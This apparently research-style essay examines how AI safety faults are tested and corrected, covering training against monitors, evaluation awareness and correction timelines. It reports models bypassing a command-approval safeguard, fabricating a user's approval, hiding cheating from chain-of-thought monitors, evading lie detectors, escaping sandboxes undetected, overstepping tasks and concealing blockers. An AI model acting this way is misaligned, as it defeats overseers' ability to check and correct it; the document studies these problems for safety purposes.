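| Chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 tries | 6.5% for Fable 5, 4.8% for Opus 5 | 1.0% |

Progress was uneven, however. Mythos 5.1 showed less misaligned behaviour overall than Mythos 5 but slightly more than Opus 5. It was more likely than Opus 5 to help with misuse and to accept claims of permission it couldn't verify. It was also less honest under pressure than recent models, because it more often followed instructions to say things it knew were false when it judged the harm to be low. It gave bad answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often too, though the safety instructions in the system prompt of Anthropic's chat service reduced this.

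A regression of this kind could cancel out a repair for the phone company. The new model might always ask for an account number, but then accept a caller's claim to be the customer's husband and to have permission. A test that contained only the original leak would not reveal this problem.

Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-sized model, also improved in some ways and got worse in others. In its summary of Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that the model did better than Sonnet 4.6 on most alignment measures and was much less prone to sycophancy and inventing facts. But it was slightly more likely to follow harmful system prompts. In one set of coding tests related to hacking, it refused malicious requests much more reliably but also refused more harmless ones.

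Comparisons between model versions can mislead when the tasks or the attacks used in testing differ. Mythos 5.1 misused no credentials on the fixed set of older tasks, but its rate across all its training tasks, including newer ones, was 0.43%, counting failed and abandoned attempts. Comparing that rate with the older models' rate of below 0.01% would suggest a large regression, but the models had faced different tasks. Similarly, when Gray Swan, a security company, built a stronger automated attacker for the same 40 coding scenarios, the share of attacks that succeeded against Fable 5.1 rose from 9.26% to 56.87%, although the model had not changed.

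The 9.26% is misleading because it mostly reflects attacks on an older model, Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1 has safeguards that hand certain requests to Opus 4.8, and this happened to 95% of the requests that got a valid response. Fable 5.1 answered 369 requests itself, and no attack on those succeeded. On the same test, attacks succeeded 2.68% of the time against Opus 5 and 0.3% against Sonnet 5, so the system had become less secure against these attacks even though its newest and most capable model had not.

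Rare faults are the hardest to compare between versions. Anthropic's audit runs about 4,100 sessions per model. If a model did something dangerous in one session out of 10,000, the chance that the audit would miss it completely is (1 − 0.0001)^4100, or about 66%. A new version could therefore appear to have lost a fault it still has, or to have developed one its predecessor already had. An outside partner caught Fable 5.1 reading files outside its sandbox in one of thousands of trials, then searched its own records and found that Fable 5 had done the same thing earlier.

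### Taking a skill out of the training data

Most of the corrections described so far change how a model behaves, but a developer can also try to prevent a model from learning how to do something harmful. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data for its model Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, 2026), this reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for its predecessor.

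The new model would thus have gained 57.5 points without the removal, which reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. One likely reason the reduction was so small is that hacking depends heavily on ordinary programming skill, which Moonshot had good reason to keep. On this measure, the new version is much more dangerous than the old one, despite the company's serious effort to limit misuse.

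Leaving hacking out of a model's training still makes sense for a company that publishes its weights. Anthropic can block hacking requests to Fable with a separate program because customers reach the model through Anthropic's servers. Anyone who downloads Kimi can run it without such a program. To add the missing training, they would have to train the model themselves, which is possible with the weights but takes more effort and skill than deleting a filter.

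### How much of the cycle AI now does

AI systems already do part of the work at almost every step. For Mythos 5.1, they screened training episodes, acted as the investigator in the audit, scored the results and generated many of the tests. Anthropic's experts also read hundreds of transcripts themselves, and human readers were the first to notice the password-guessing.

Companies have begun to publish estimates of how much AI contributes to their research as a whole. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, had led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate is rough because it relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

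In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents had completed without help 46% of the research tasks they received in October that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. So AI may speed up finding faults much more than releasing a repaired version.

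*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that AI speeds up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly up to 3. If Claude had done its 26% of the work instantly and the rest had gone at the old pace, research would have been only about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). The most likely explanation for the difference is that Claude also speeds up work that people lead, though the two estimates use different methods and may cover different periods.

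In a separate evaluation, METR (2026) judged it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and development, but acknowledged uncertainty. It based this judgment on observations from September and limited information from Anthropic, which could review and edit the summary. Mowshowitz disputes Anthropic's conclusion that the model has not crossed one of the company's risk thresholds for autonomy. Mowshowitz and Anthropic disagree more about how much acceleration of AI research should count as dangerous than about whether it is happening.

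### Where the agent ends and the developer begins

An agent that works on its successor's training does not change itself by doing so. In the rule θ′ = f(θ, τ, r), its own θ stays fixed, and the results of its work go into the f that will produce a different model. Gao and colleagues judge who is learning by who selects the data and schedules the updates. By that standard, the company is still the learner, but its staff do less and less of the selecting.

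Approval is the most important step here, and AI has started to take part in it. Before publishing its assessment of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave Mythos 5 access to many internal discussions and asked it whether the draft was fair. Mythos 5 judged the draft accurate but listed omissions, including two further observations by outside partners and some known gaps in the tests. Anthropic published the review and replied to it. This is a useful additional check, and more than most companies publish, but it is not independent, because Anthropic also trained Mythos 5 and the two models may share blind spots.

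Anthropic's staff also use new models for their own work before release, so an agent can change the environment in which people and agents are developing it. In one case, the program that approves or blocks an agent's commands had stopped working, and a near-final version of Fable 5.1 wrote a script that would run any command added to a text file. The script would let it get around future outages too, and it saved the method as a skill. In another case, a check required the user's explicit approval before a deletion, and Fable 5.1 supplied a quotation the user had never written.

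Such cases made up less than 0.01% of the outputs that Anthropic monitored, and the company found no sign that the model was pursuing a goal of its own. But the saved skill was a lasting change made inside Anthropic, which is responsible for approving such changes, and nobody had approved it. If a later agent had loaded the skill while checking training environments, the program meant to review its commands would have missed the ones it ran during an outage.

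## When selecting models on safety tests removes a fault and when it hides it

A developer can use a safety test during training and reward the model each time it passes, or keep the test back until training is over and discard any model that fails. Both methods yield a model that passes, but the pass is much better evidence of safety if the test played no part in training.

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, an essay on this choice, describes an example from the AI safety researcher Matt MacDermott. (CoT, or chain of thought, is the reasoning a model writes out before it acts or answers.) A developer has a long list of ideas for training an AI, but only 10% of them would produce an aligned model, meaning one that does what its developers intended even when nobody is checking. The developer also has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. The developer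 picks an idea at random, trains a model and runs the test. If the model fails, the developer discards it and picks another idea.

Out of 1,000 models trained this way, 100 would be aligned, and 90 of those would pass. Of the 900 misaligned models, 90 would also pass. A model that passes therefore has a 50% chance of being aligned. Since 180 of the 1,000 pass, the developer needs about 5.6 attempts on average (1/0.18) to get a model that passes.

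Now suppose the developer also trains the models with a penalty for failing the test. MacDermott assumes that the test is easy to get round, so that a small change to the weights can make a misaligned model pass while leaving it misaligned. Gradient descent makes small changes that reduce the penalty, so it will probably make this one. In the worst case all 1,000 models pass but still only 100 are aligned, so the probability that a model that passes is aligned is 10%, the same as before the test.

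Real developers usually do something in between. They run a test, adjust the training and run the test again. Suppose this tuning raises the pass rate of misaligned models from 10% to 50% without making any more models aligned. Now 90 aligned and 450 misaligned models pass, and the probability that a passing model is aligned falls to 90/540, or about 17%.

| How the developer uses the test | Misaligned models that pass | Average attempts until a pass | Chance that a passing model is aligned |
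|---|---|---|---|
| Only to discard models | 10% | 5.6 | 50% |
| To guide repeated tuning | 50% | 1.9 | 17% |
| As a training target that every model learns to meet | 100% | 1 | 10% |

A developer could easily mistake this for progress, because models pass sooner as the test becomes less informative.

A fault can stay hidden without the model deceiving anyone. If the developer of the phone company's model tuned it on invented customers with similar names, the model might learn to ask for an account number whenever it gives out an address. Or it might learn to ask only when two similar names appear in the test's layout, and it would still pass. Learning the test instead of the behaviour it samples is called overfitting. A developer can cause it even without training on the test, by keeping whichever changes happen to raise the score.

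### How far the example holds

The result depends heavily on the starting figures. If only 1% of candidates are aligned, and aligned models are twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a pass raises the probability of alignment to only about 2%. MacDermott accepts this. MacDermott gave the example in reply to the view that a developer who detects misalignment must either stop or train against the detector. It shows that discarding models can be a useful alternative if some of the ideas work.

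Critics also pointed out that training ideas tend to succeed or fail together, because they come from the same community and most use the same kind of model. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be fairly easy, so that 20% of ideas work, or so hard that none do. The average is still 10%, and a model that passes on the first attempt still has a 50% chance of being aligned. But a developer who keeps trying will eventually get a pass in either case, so the chance that the passing model is aligned falls to about 35%. If the first ten models fail, alignment is probably hard, and a model that passes on the eleventh attempt has only a 19% chance of being aligned.

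Another objection is that training and validation are not cleanly separate. Ordinary training already rewards many things that tend to go with alignment, such as following instructions, and training on a safety test might produce more aligned models as well as more disguised ones. The odds that a passing model is aligned are

odds before the test × P(pass | aligned) / P(pass | misaligned)

In the table, tuning lowers the ratio on the right from 9 to 1.8. If it also raised the share of aligned candidates from 10% to about 36%, a model that passed would again have a 50% chance of being aligned. Tuning could do this, particularly early in training, when a model may not yet be able to get round the test and its habits are still forming.

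Discarding models is also expensive. At a pass rate of 18%, a developer who can afford two full training runs has about a one-in-three chance of getting a model that passes. Repeating only the post-training costs less, but the new models share a base model and much of their data, so they are likely to share faults too.

These objections show that training on a safety test can be worthwhile, but they don't make the score on that test good evidence afterwards. GPT-5's low sycophancy score, for example, is weaker evidence because OpenAI had also used such scores as a reward in training. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* recommends deciding in advance which measures to train on and which to keep for evaluation. That seems right, though it doesn't settle how often training on a measure hides a fault.

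### Experiments on training against detectors

Whether selecting models on safety tests removes a fault or hides it depends on which behaviour earns the most reward. Suppose a coding model earns 1 when its code passes a set of checks and loses 1 when a detector catches it cheating. Honest work passes the checks 60% of the time, so it earns 0.6 on average. An open cheat always passes, but the detector catches it 90% of the time, so it earns 0.1. If the detector catches a disguised cheat only 20% of the time, that cheat earns 0.8, and training will favour it. Adding a second detector that independently catches half of the disguised cheats raises the combined detection rate to 60%. The disguised cheat then earns 0.4, less than honest work, so training will favour honest work.

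*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* summarises experiments that broadly fit this picture. OpenAI penalised a coding model when a monitor found signs of cheating in the model's chain of thought. The model kept cheating but stopped making its intention obvious in its reasoning. A commenter, Josh Levy, noted that the monitor could not see the model's code edits, so rewording the reasoning was probably easier than solving the problem honestly.

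Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to slip backdoors (hidden security holes) past monitors. The model used its reasoning to devise subtler backdoors when the monitor saw only the finished code, and to argue that the backdoor was harmless when the monitor read the reasoning. When Anthropic used both monitors, reasoning no longer helped the model get backdoors past them.

The research organisation FAR trained models against lie detectors that read their internal activity. When the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies, models learned to evade it and lied more than 85% of the time. They lied less than 25% of the time when the detector caught more than about 80%, or when the training method kept them close to an honest original model. The essay calls these models "genuinely honest", which overstates the result if they still lied in, say, a fifth of cases.

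Kaufmann and colleagues found that training on the chain of thought makes it less useful to a monitor when the reward for the reasoning conflicts with the reward for the result. A developer can therefore reward clear reasoning with little danger, but penalising any mention of a cheat is much riskier while the cheat still earns reward.

Unlike a developer training a new model, the researchers in these experiments knew, or could check, when a model was lying or cheating. In the coding example, honest work is the best strategy only if the detectors catch more than 40% of disguised cheats, which are the ones the developer hasn't seen. Bronson Schoen, quoted in the essay, says companies tend to adopt a useful technique unless someone has already shown that it causes concealment, and thinks the burden of proof should be reversed.

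It is safer to use a detector to find a fault and then fix whatever rewarded it, as Anthropic did with its faulty login tasks. Removing a task gives a model no reason to hide the fault. The essay also suggests having a model describe the fault as a general principle and training on that principle, which should discourage disguised versions of the fault as well as the one the detector caught.

### Which motives survive rewards and inspections

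*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* considers a more worrying way to pass, in which an AI behaves well during inspection to serve some other aim. In the paper's model, training strengthens a computation inside an AI when it leads to behaviour that gets the computation selected. A "motivation" is a computation that favours actions expected to bring about a particular outcome. The term is used to predict behaviour and doesn't imply that the AI has anything like a human desire.

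Rewards and inspections select for different motivations. If a reward is faulty, a model that does what its developers intended will score lower than one that also cheats when cheating raises its score. When developers then inspect the model, they can, for example, credibly offer it a high reward for doing something harmful or useless, which the essay calls an "honest test". A model that seeks reward will accept and reveal its motivation. A model that seeks to be released will decline, because accepting would prompt the developers to train the habit out or withhold the model.

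| What the model is after | When training rewards are faulty | Under inspection | After release |
|---|---|---|---|
| What its developers intended | Scores lower than a cheat | Passes | Behaves as intended |
| Reward | Scores highly | Fails an honest test | Probably follows whatever resembles reward |
| Being released and used | Scores highly | Passes if it recognises the inspection | Probably does what keeps it in use |
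| A long-term goal it can pursue only after release | Scores highly | Passes if it recognises the inspection | May try to gain power |
| A patchwork of narrow aims, such as getting code past its checks | Scores highly on familiar tasks | Depends on which situations come up | Varies widely |

Suppose that of 100 candidate models, 10 have the intended motivation, 80 seek reward and 10 behave well in order to be released. If inspection removes 76 of the reward-seekers and no other models, 24 remain. The chance of picking a model with the intended motivation rises from 10% to 42%, and so does the chance of picking a release-seeker. The inspection doesn't help the developer tell these two kinds of model apart.

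The essay gives several reasons not to read this as a forecast. Training doesn't optimise models hard enough to leave only the highest-scoring motivations, and much of current models' behaviour still comes from pre-training. A model with a hidden goal may also mistake a test for a real opportunity to pursue that goal, and get caught. Nobody knows how common such goals are, so the figures of 80 and 10 are only illustrative.

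A milder version of the problem seems more likely today. A developer who keeps finding bad behaviour may train the model on situations very similar to its tests. This can teach the model to behave well specifically in evaluations, or to get better at recognising them. The essay suggests that this happened to some extent with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Selection can also build up over generations of models. Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, gave each simulated model a set of "beliefs", each with a score on a safety test and a true value to the world. Models with higher scores contributed more to the next generation. If score and value follow normal distributions centred on zero, with correlation ρ, the share of beliefs that score well but do harm is at first

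1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/2π

This is 25% for a useless test (ρ = 0) and still about 10% for a good one (ρ = 0.8). In a later simulation, Eicher drew beliefs from benign, neutral and deceptive groups. The benign and deceptive beliefs scored equally well on average, so selection mostly removed the neutral ones. The deceptive group supplied 10% of the beliefs at the start, and about 32% of the final beliefs scored well but did harm. The true increase is probably smaller, because the 32% also counts harmful beliefs from the neutral group. Stronger selection made little difference to the final share. The simulation contains no real AI systems, so it illustrates how a fixed test can fail but not how often it does.

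### Do models recognise tests?

A model that behaves well only during tests must have some way to recognize them. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that, in all six models it examined, a simple classifier could partly separate test prompts from real ones using the model's internal activity. Given one prompt of each kind, the classifier ranked them correctly more than 70% of the time at the best layer, compared with 50% for guessing.

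Newer models often raise the possibility themselves that they are being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reported that, in the institute's pre-release tests, a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the same figure. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading its chain of thought.

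A model can consider the possibility without believing it or acting on it, so the 96% doesn't show that the model behaved differently in 96% of cases. A model can also be aware that it is being tested without saying so. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* found that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%.

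The effect on behaviour matters more, but there is less evidence about it. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) measured how often two Claude models took a forbidden shortcut in a task designed to tempt them. In half of the comparison, the prompt began with a statement that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour.

| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
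|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

A developer who always included the line would conclude that the new version had cut cheating by almost 90%. Without the line, it cut cheating by 40%. So some of the improvement was probably real, and some appeared only when the model was told about the test. peralice did this work in a couple of days on one task and calls it very tentative, but the same mixture could explain larger published improvements, such as the one in Anthropic's weakened-sandbox test.

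Anthropic has tried to measure the effect using the model's internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how an investigator with tools for reading that activity reviews each transcript from the automated audit, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that awareness of being tested was connected to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, it's hard to know how far to discount the audit's results.

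Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reported that removing a model's awareness of a test increased covert misbehaviour and adding awareness reduced it. By contrast, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they mentioned being tested. It also cites evidence that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. These findings are compatible if the effect of test awareness depends on the model and the task. For example, Fable 5.1 hardly responded to peralice's extra line, while its successor responded strongly.

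Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. According to *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a model may misbehave in a test because it has concluded that its actions have no consequences. This was one possible excuse for Mythos 5 after it acted against real people in the UK institute's hacking exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but gave invalid grounds for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model claims to be in a simulation.

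Newer models behaved better in this kind of situation, but Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the cause was better training or awareness of being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). More runs of the same test can't settle this, because the newer models would pass under either explanation.

### Keeping a test informative

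A developer should keep at least one set of tests out of tuning. Staff who adjust training in response to a test's results are fitting the model to that test, even if its questions never appear in the training data. The developer can reserve the set for the release decision and log every use, including failures, since a pass on the eleventh attempt is weaker evidence than a pass on the first. The reserved tests also have to differ in substance from those used in training. If both sets use the same invented customers, a model that has overfitted to the training tests will probably pass the reserved ones too.

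The same applies to detectors that read a model's internal activity. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* quotes the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, who thinks developers could train against a fixed detector and then build a new one to evaluate the finished model. Nanda is more worried about repeatedly updating the detector during training, which might teach the model to represent things in a way that no such detector can read.

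Even reserved tests become less reliable over time. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes how answers to BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, leaked onto the web through papers, blog posts and code sites. In some cases, Opus 4.6 worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers. New questions prevent this but make it harder to compare model versions, so a developer needs to run the old model on the new questions too.

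Several independent measures are much stronger than one. If MacDermott's developer had a second test as accurate as the first, with unrelated errors, 81 aligned and 9 misaligned models out of 1,000 would pass both. A model that passed both would have a 90% chance of being aligned, although the developer would need about 11 attempts to get such a model. If misaligned models pass both tests for the same reason, such as recognising that they are being tested, the second test adds almost nothing.

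The measures should therefore depend on different kinds of evidence. In *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), Apollo Research asks developers to support four claims about whether a model would subvert its developers: that training never rewarded subversion, that strong tests found no tendency towards it, that the model never attempted it while working inside the company, and that monitors would detect reasoning about it. A model that recognises tests undermines the second claim but does not change the records of what training rewarded.

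The fourth claim is getting harder to support. According to 凤凰网科技, the institute found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without written reasoning, maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Monitors that watch only actions are also performing worse. In the weakest simulated sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's escape attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs.

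Researchers can also try to remove a model's awareness that it is being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. They then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. The method worked on a behaviour the researchers had trained into the model, and it may work less well on one that nobody knows about. Apollo Research (2026) wants outside evaluators to have the access they need for such methods.

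The most direct safeguard is to compare test results with real use. If an agent leaks addresses in one in 1,000 test chats but one in 100 real chats, either the tests are unrepresentative or the model behaves differently in them, and the developer should not rely on the test score until it knows which. The comparison should start while only the developer's staff are using the model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development.

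Complaints miss many leaks, so the phone company could have a program check every address the agent gives out against the account number in that chat. The check works the same way whether or not the model suspects a test. But it covers only one fault and needs the phone company's logs, which the model's developer may not be able to see.

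## How fast a safety mistake can be corrected, and how far the correction reaches

A program that compares every address with the account number could flag a leak within seconds, but the phone company's agent would go on leaking addresses until somebody corrected it. Someone has to notice the fault, find its cause, prepare a change, check the change and roll it out to every running copy. If these steps follow one another, the correction takes

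T = detection + diagnosis + change + checking + rollout

and a system that gives r harmful replies a day gives about rT of them in the meantime.

A hypothetical system that gives 1,000 harmful replies a day would give about 208 in five hours, the shortest interval between Cursor's checkpoints. It would give 3,000 in three days and 90,000 in 90 days. These figures assume someone notices the fault immediately. The last column shows what happens if nobody notices for a month.

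| Time from noticing the fault to full rollout | Harmful replies if someone notices at once | Harmful replies if someone notices after 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 208 | 30,208 |
| 3 days | 3,000 | 33,000 |
| 90 days | 90,000 | 120,000 |

After the month's delay, shortening the repair from three days to five hours would prevent 2,792 harmful replies, about 8% of the total. Noticing the fault two weeks sooner would prevent 14,000. Real delays can be much longer than a month. From January to August 2026, Anthropic overlooked one of the break-ins its model carried out during security tests.

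Detection time depends on how likely each harmful reply is to produce a report that someone at the company recognises as a fault. If each reply independently has a one in 30,000 chance of doing so, the system gives 30,000 harmful replies on average before the first such report, which takes a month at 1,000 a day. A system with ten times as many users would get its first report in three days, but it would have done the same amount of harm by then and would do ten times as much on each day of the repair. For leaked addresses, the chance of such a report is probably low because the person whose address the agent gave out isn't in the chat.

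Checking and rollout also take time. A company in a hurry may be tempted to skip the checks, but if the correction is faulty, the company has to repeat the whole process to fix the new fault. A gradual rollout also lets harmful replies continue for longer. If the company in the example moves its copies to the new version at a steady pace over four days, about half of them are still uncorrected on average, so the system gives another 2,000 harmful replies. The benefit is that staff can stop the rollout early if the new version turns out to be worse.

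### The levels compared

Each speed in this table is the time from when someone knows what to change until the change is in use. The speeds are rough estimates, except for the two given for a named case.

| Correction | Speed | Reach | Durability | Side effects | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the session | Seconds | One session | Until the session ends or a summary omits it | Few outside the session | End the session |
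| Memory edit | Minutes | Sessions that load the entry | Until someone changes the entry or the search stops finding it | The agent may apply it where it doesn't fit | Easy, except for summaries and skills derived from it |
| System prompt | Minutes to hours | Every session with that prompt | Until someone edits the prompt | Can change replies to unrelated requests | Easy |
| Input or output filter | Hours to days | Everything that passes through the filter | Until users find a way round it | Blocks some harmless requests | Easy |
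| Rollback | About a day for GPT-4o | Every copy the company runs | Until a later update brings the fault back | Loses the update's improvements | Easy if the company keeps the newer version |
| Weight update | Five hours at Cursor, often weeks elsewhere | Every copy with the new weights | Until later training weakens it | Can damage other behaviour | Restore the earlier checkpoint, which undoes everything since |
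| New generation | Months | Everyone who moves to the new model | Long, if the developer keeps the data and tests | May bring new faults | Return to the old model, if it is still on offer |

The quick corrections in the upper rows work only where a scaffold or filter applies them. A change to the weights works wherever the model runs, but takes longer and is harder to target.

Rollback requires unusually little diagnosis, because an operator only has to know which update came before the problem. But it doesn't help if the previous version had the same fault, as with the password-guessing that Anthropic found in every Claude model it tried.

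### Grok's sixteen hours

In July 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, began posting extremist replies and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* gives xAI's timeline. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, the company updated code that prepares the bot's input. This brought back discarded instructions that changed how Grok interpreted users' posts. The update was live for 16 hours, until xAI temporarily disabled the bot on the afternoon of July 8. The company later removed the old code, restructured the system and published the new system prompt.

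The first public explanation was different. On July 9, xAI's founder, Elon Musk, wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and so was open to manipulation. Both explanations may be true, since the old instructions could have made the bot more compliant, but they require different corrections. A developer might train an overly compliant model to resist manipulation by users, but can correct a bad instruction by deleting it. xAI didn't need to know the cause before acting, because pausing the bot stops the posts either way.

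xAI said in a statement quoted by Wccftech that the root cause was "independent of the underlying language model". If so, retraining would have taken far longer and left the bad instructions in place. But this is xAI's account of its own failure, and what happened a week later suggests that instructions were not Grok's only problem. Willison (2025) reported on July 15 that users who asked Grok 4, the latest model, "What do you think?" could get an answer based on Musk's views. The model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion, then searched for what xAI or Musk had said on the subject. xAI responded by changing the prompt again, adding a line that told Grok to base its answers on independent analysis.

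That line was a quick fix for a habit that probably came from training. It works only when it is in the system prompt, so a business that used the same model with its own system prompt would have to add a similar line.

### Covering for a habit with instructions

OpenAI made a comparable correction in November 2026, but before the models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, reached customers. In two of OpenAI's tests, they failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did, according to the company's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers the problem in a section headed "Blocker Deception". OpenAI substantially reduced the omissions by adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent.

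The fault is more serious because it makes other faults take longer to detect. Suppose the phone company asks an agent to remove former customers from its records, but the list of former customers is missing. If the agent reports the job as done, staff have no reason to check the records until a former customer complains.

By adding instructions, OpenAI could release the models without retraining them. But the instructions are part of Codex, so they don't apply when customers call the models from their own software. Those customers would have to learn about the problem and then write their own instructions. Even in Codex, the instructions substantially reduce omissions but don't eliminate them, and users are unlikely to spot the ones that remain.

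A habit can be corrected more thoroughly in a new generation of models, because the correction then works under any system prompt. After its models broke into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI built a test of whether a model oversteps its task when the task is difficult or impossible. OpenAI reports that, without the safeguards used in its products, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised goals in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. In its safety report on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI links the better alignment to changes ranging from the mix of pre-training data to the grading during reinforcement learning.

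The result of zero is good evidence of a large change, but perhaps not of a complete one, because OpenAI modelled the test on an incident it already knew about. A new generation can also make some behaviour worse. GPT-6.2, the next release, did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests but was worse at reporting obstacles.

### Filters that adapt to new misuse

A filter is a separate program that reads requests before they reach the model, or replies before they reach the user, and blocks some of them. It is usually much smaller than the model and does only one task, so a developer can retrain it quickly.

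*Rapid Response* (2024) tested this approach on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model past its safety training. The researchers assumed that users would keep inventing new ones, and measured how well a defence adapts after a few examples. Their method generates many variations on each example, a step called proliferation, and trains a filter on the enlarged set. Retraining the filter substantially reduced the success of jailbreaks, including kinds that differed from the examples, and only modestly increased the share of harmless requests refused.

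The experiment tests the change step of a correction but not detection, because the benchmark supplies the examples. A real developer has to find them among millions of ordinary requests, and the paper lists real-time detection as a topic for further research. Someone who discovers a jailbreak and keeps it private may be able to use it for months.

Even a small increase in refusals can affect many people. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, 1,000 of them harmful. A new filter that stops 900 of those but also blocks another 0.5% of the rest would turn away about 5,000 more harmless requests a day. That may be acceptable if the harmful requests are for instructions for a weapon, but probably not if they are for rude jokes.

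Developers can make such corrections last longer and take less effort. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reran jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing to check that the model resisted them. It also trained the model so that OpenAI can make it refuse more requests from users who appear to be high-risk. The training took place before release, but OpenAI can apply this restriction quickly and only to some users.

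### Waymo limits use before it has a fix

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, has twice in 2026 taken its cars off freeways because they drove into closed lanes. The dates are public because companies that recall vehicles in the United States have to report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), its cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix once on April 11 and five times on April 19. The company's safety committee began reviewing these events on April 20. It restricted freeway driving until Waymo had improved how its operations identify and respond to closures. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked off a lane and into active construction. The company then took these steps:

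| Step | Dates in 2026 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| The committee meets and restricts freeway driving | May 18–19 | 1 |
| Waymo reviews the problem and decides on a recall | May 19–June 8 | 20 |
| Waymo gets the new software ready to install | June 8–16 | 8 |
| All 3,871 affected cars receive the software | June 16–29 | 13 |

The complete correction took 42 days, but the restriction removed most of the danger after one day. Waymo found that the software sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding another hazard. The update addressed both causes and made cars slow down when they might be in such a zone. Waymo began to return to freeways on June 25. On July 30, Bay Area freeway service was still a few days from returning, according to Barmann (2026) in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*.

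Waymo's correction did not end the closed-lane incidents. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) counts eight between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9. On November 6, a car also tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11. The department found that Waymo's earlier corrections had not ended a pattern of "recurrent incursions", according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter).

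Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips everywhere. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists five areas that had offered them. On November 19 the company filed a recall for the closed-lane problem before it had finished a remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The recall covers 4,488 cars, and the freeway restriction is the interim remedy. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these events. On the same day, it filed another recall over how its cars respond to officers directing traffic. It had finished the software update for that problem on November 6.

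It isn't clear how much the June software helped. Waymo lists 13 events for April and May and 11 for the autumn, but the fleet had grown, and a fair comparison needs the freeway miles driven in each period. The June update may have prevented many incidents and missed some less common ones. Waymo says the autumn cases arose in unusual circumstances. Still, the company corrected how its software handled planned closures in April and coned-off lanes in June, and its cars later met more closed lanes that the software couldn't handle. A developer that repairs only the version of a fault it has seen should expect other versions to appear.

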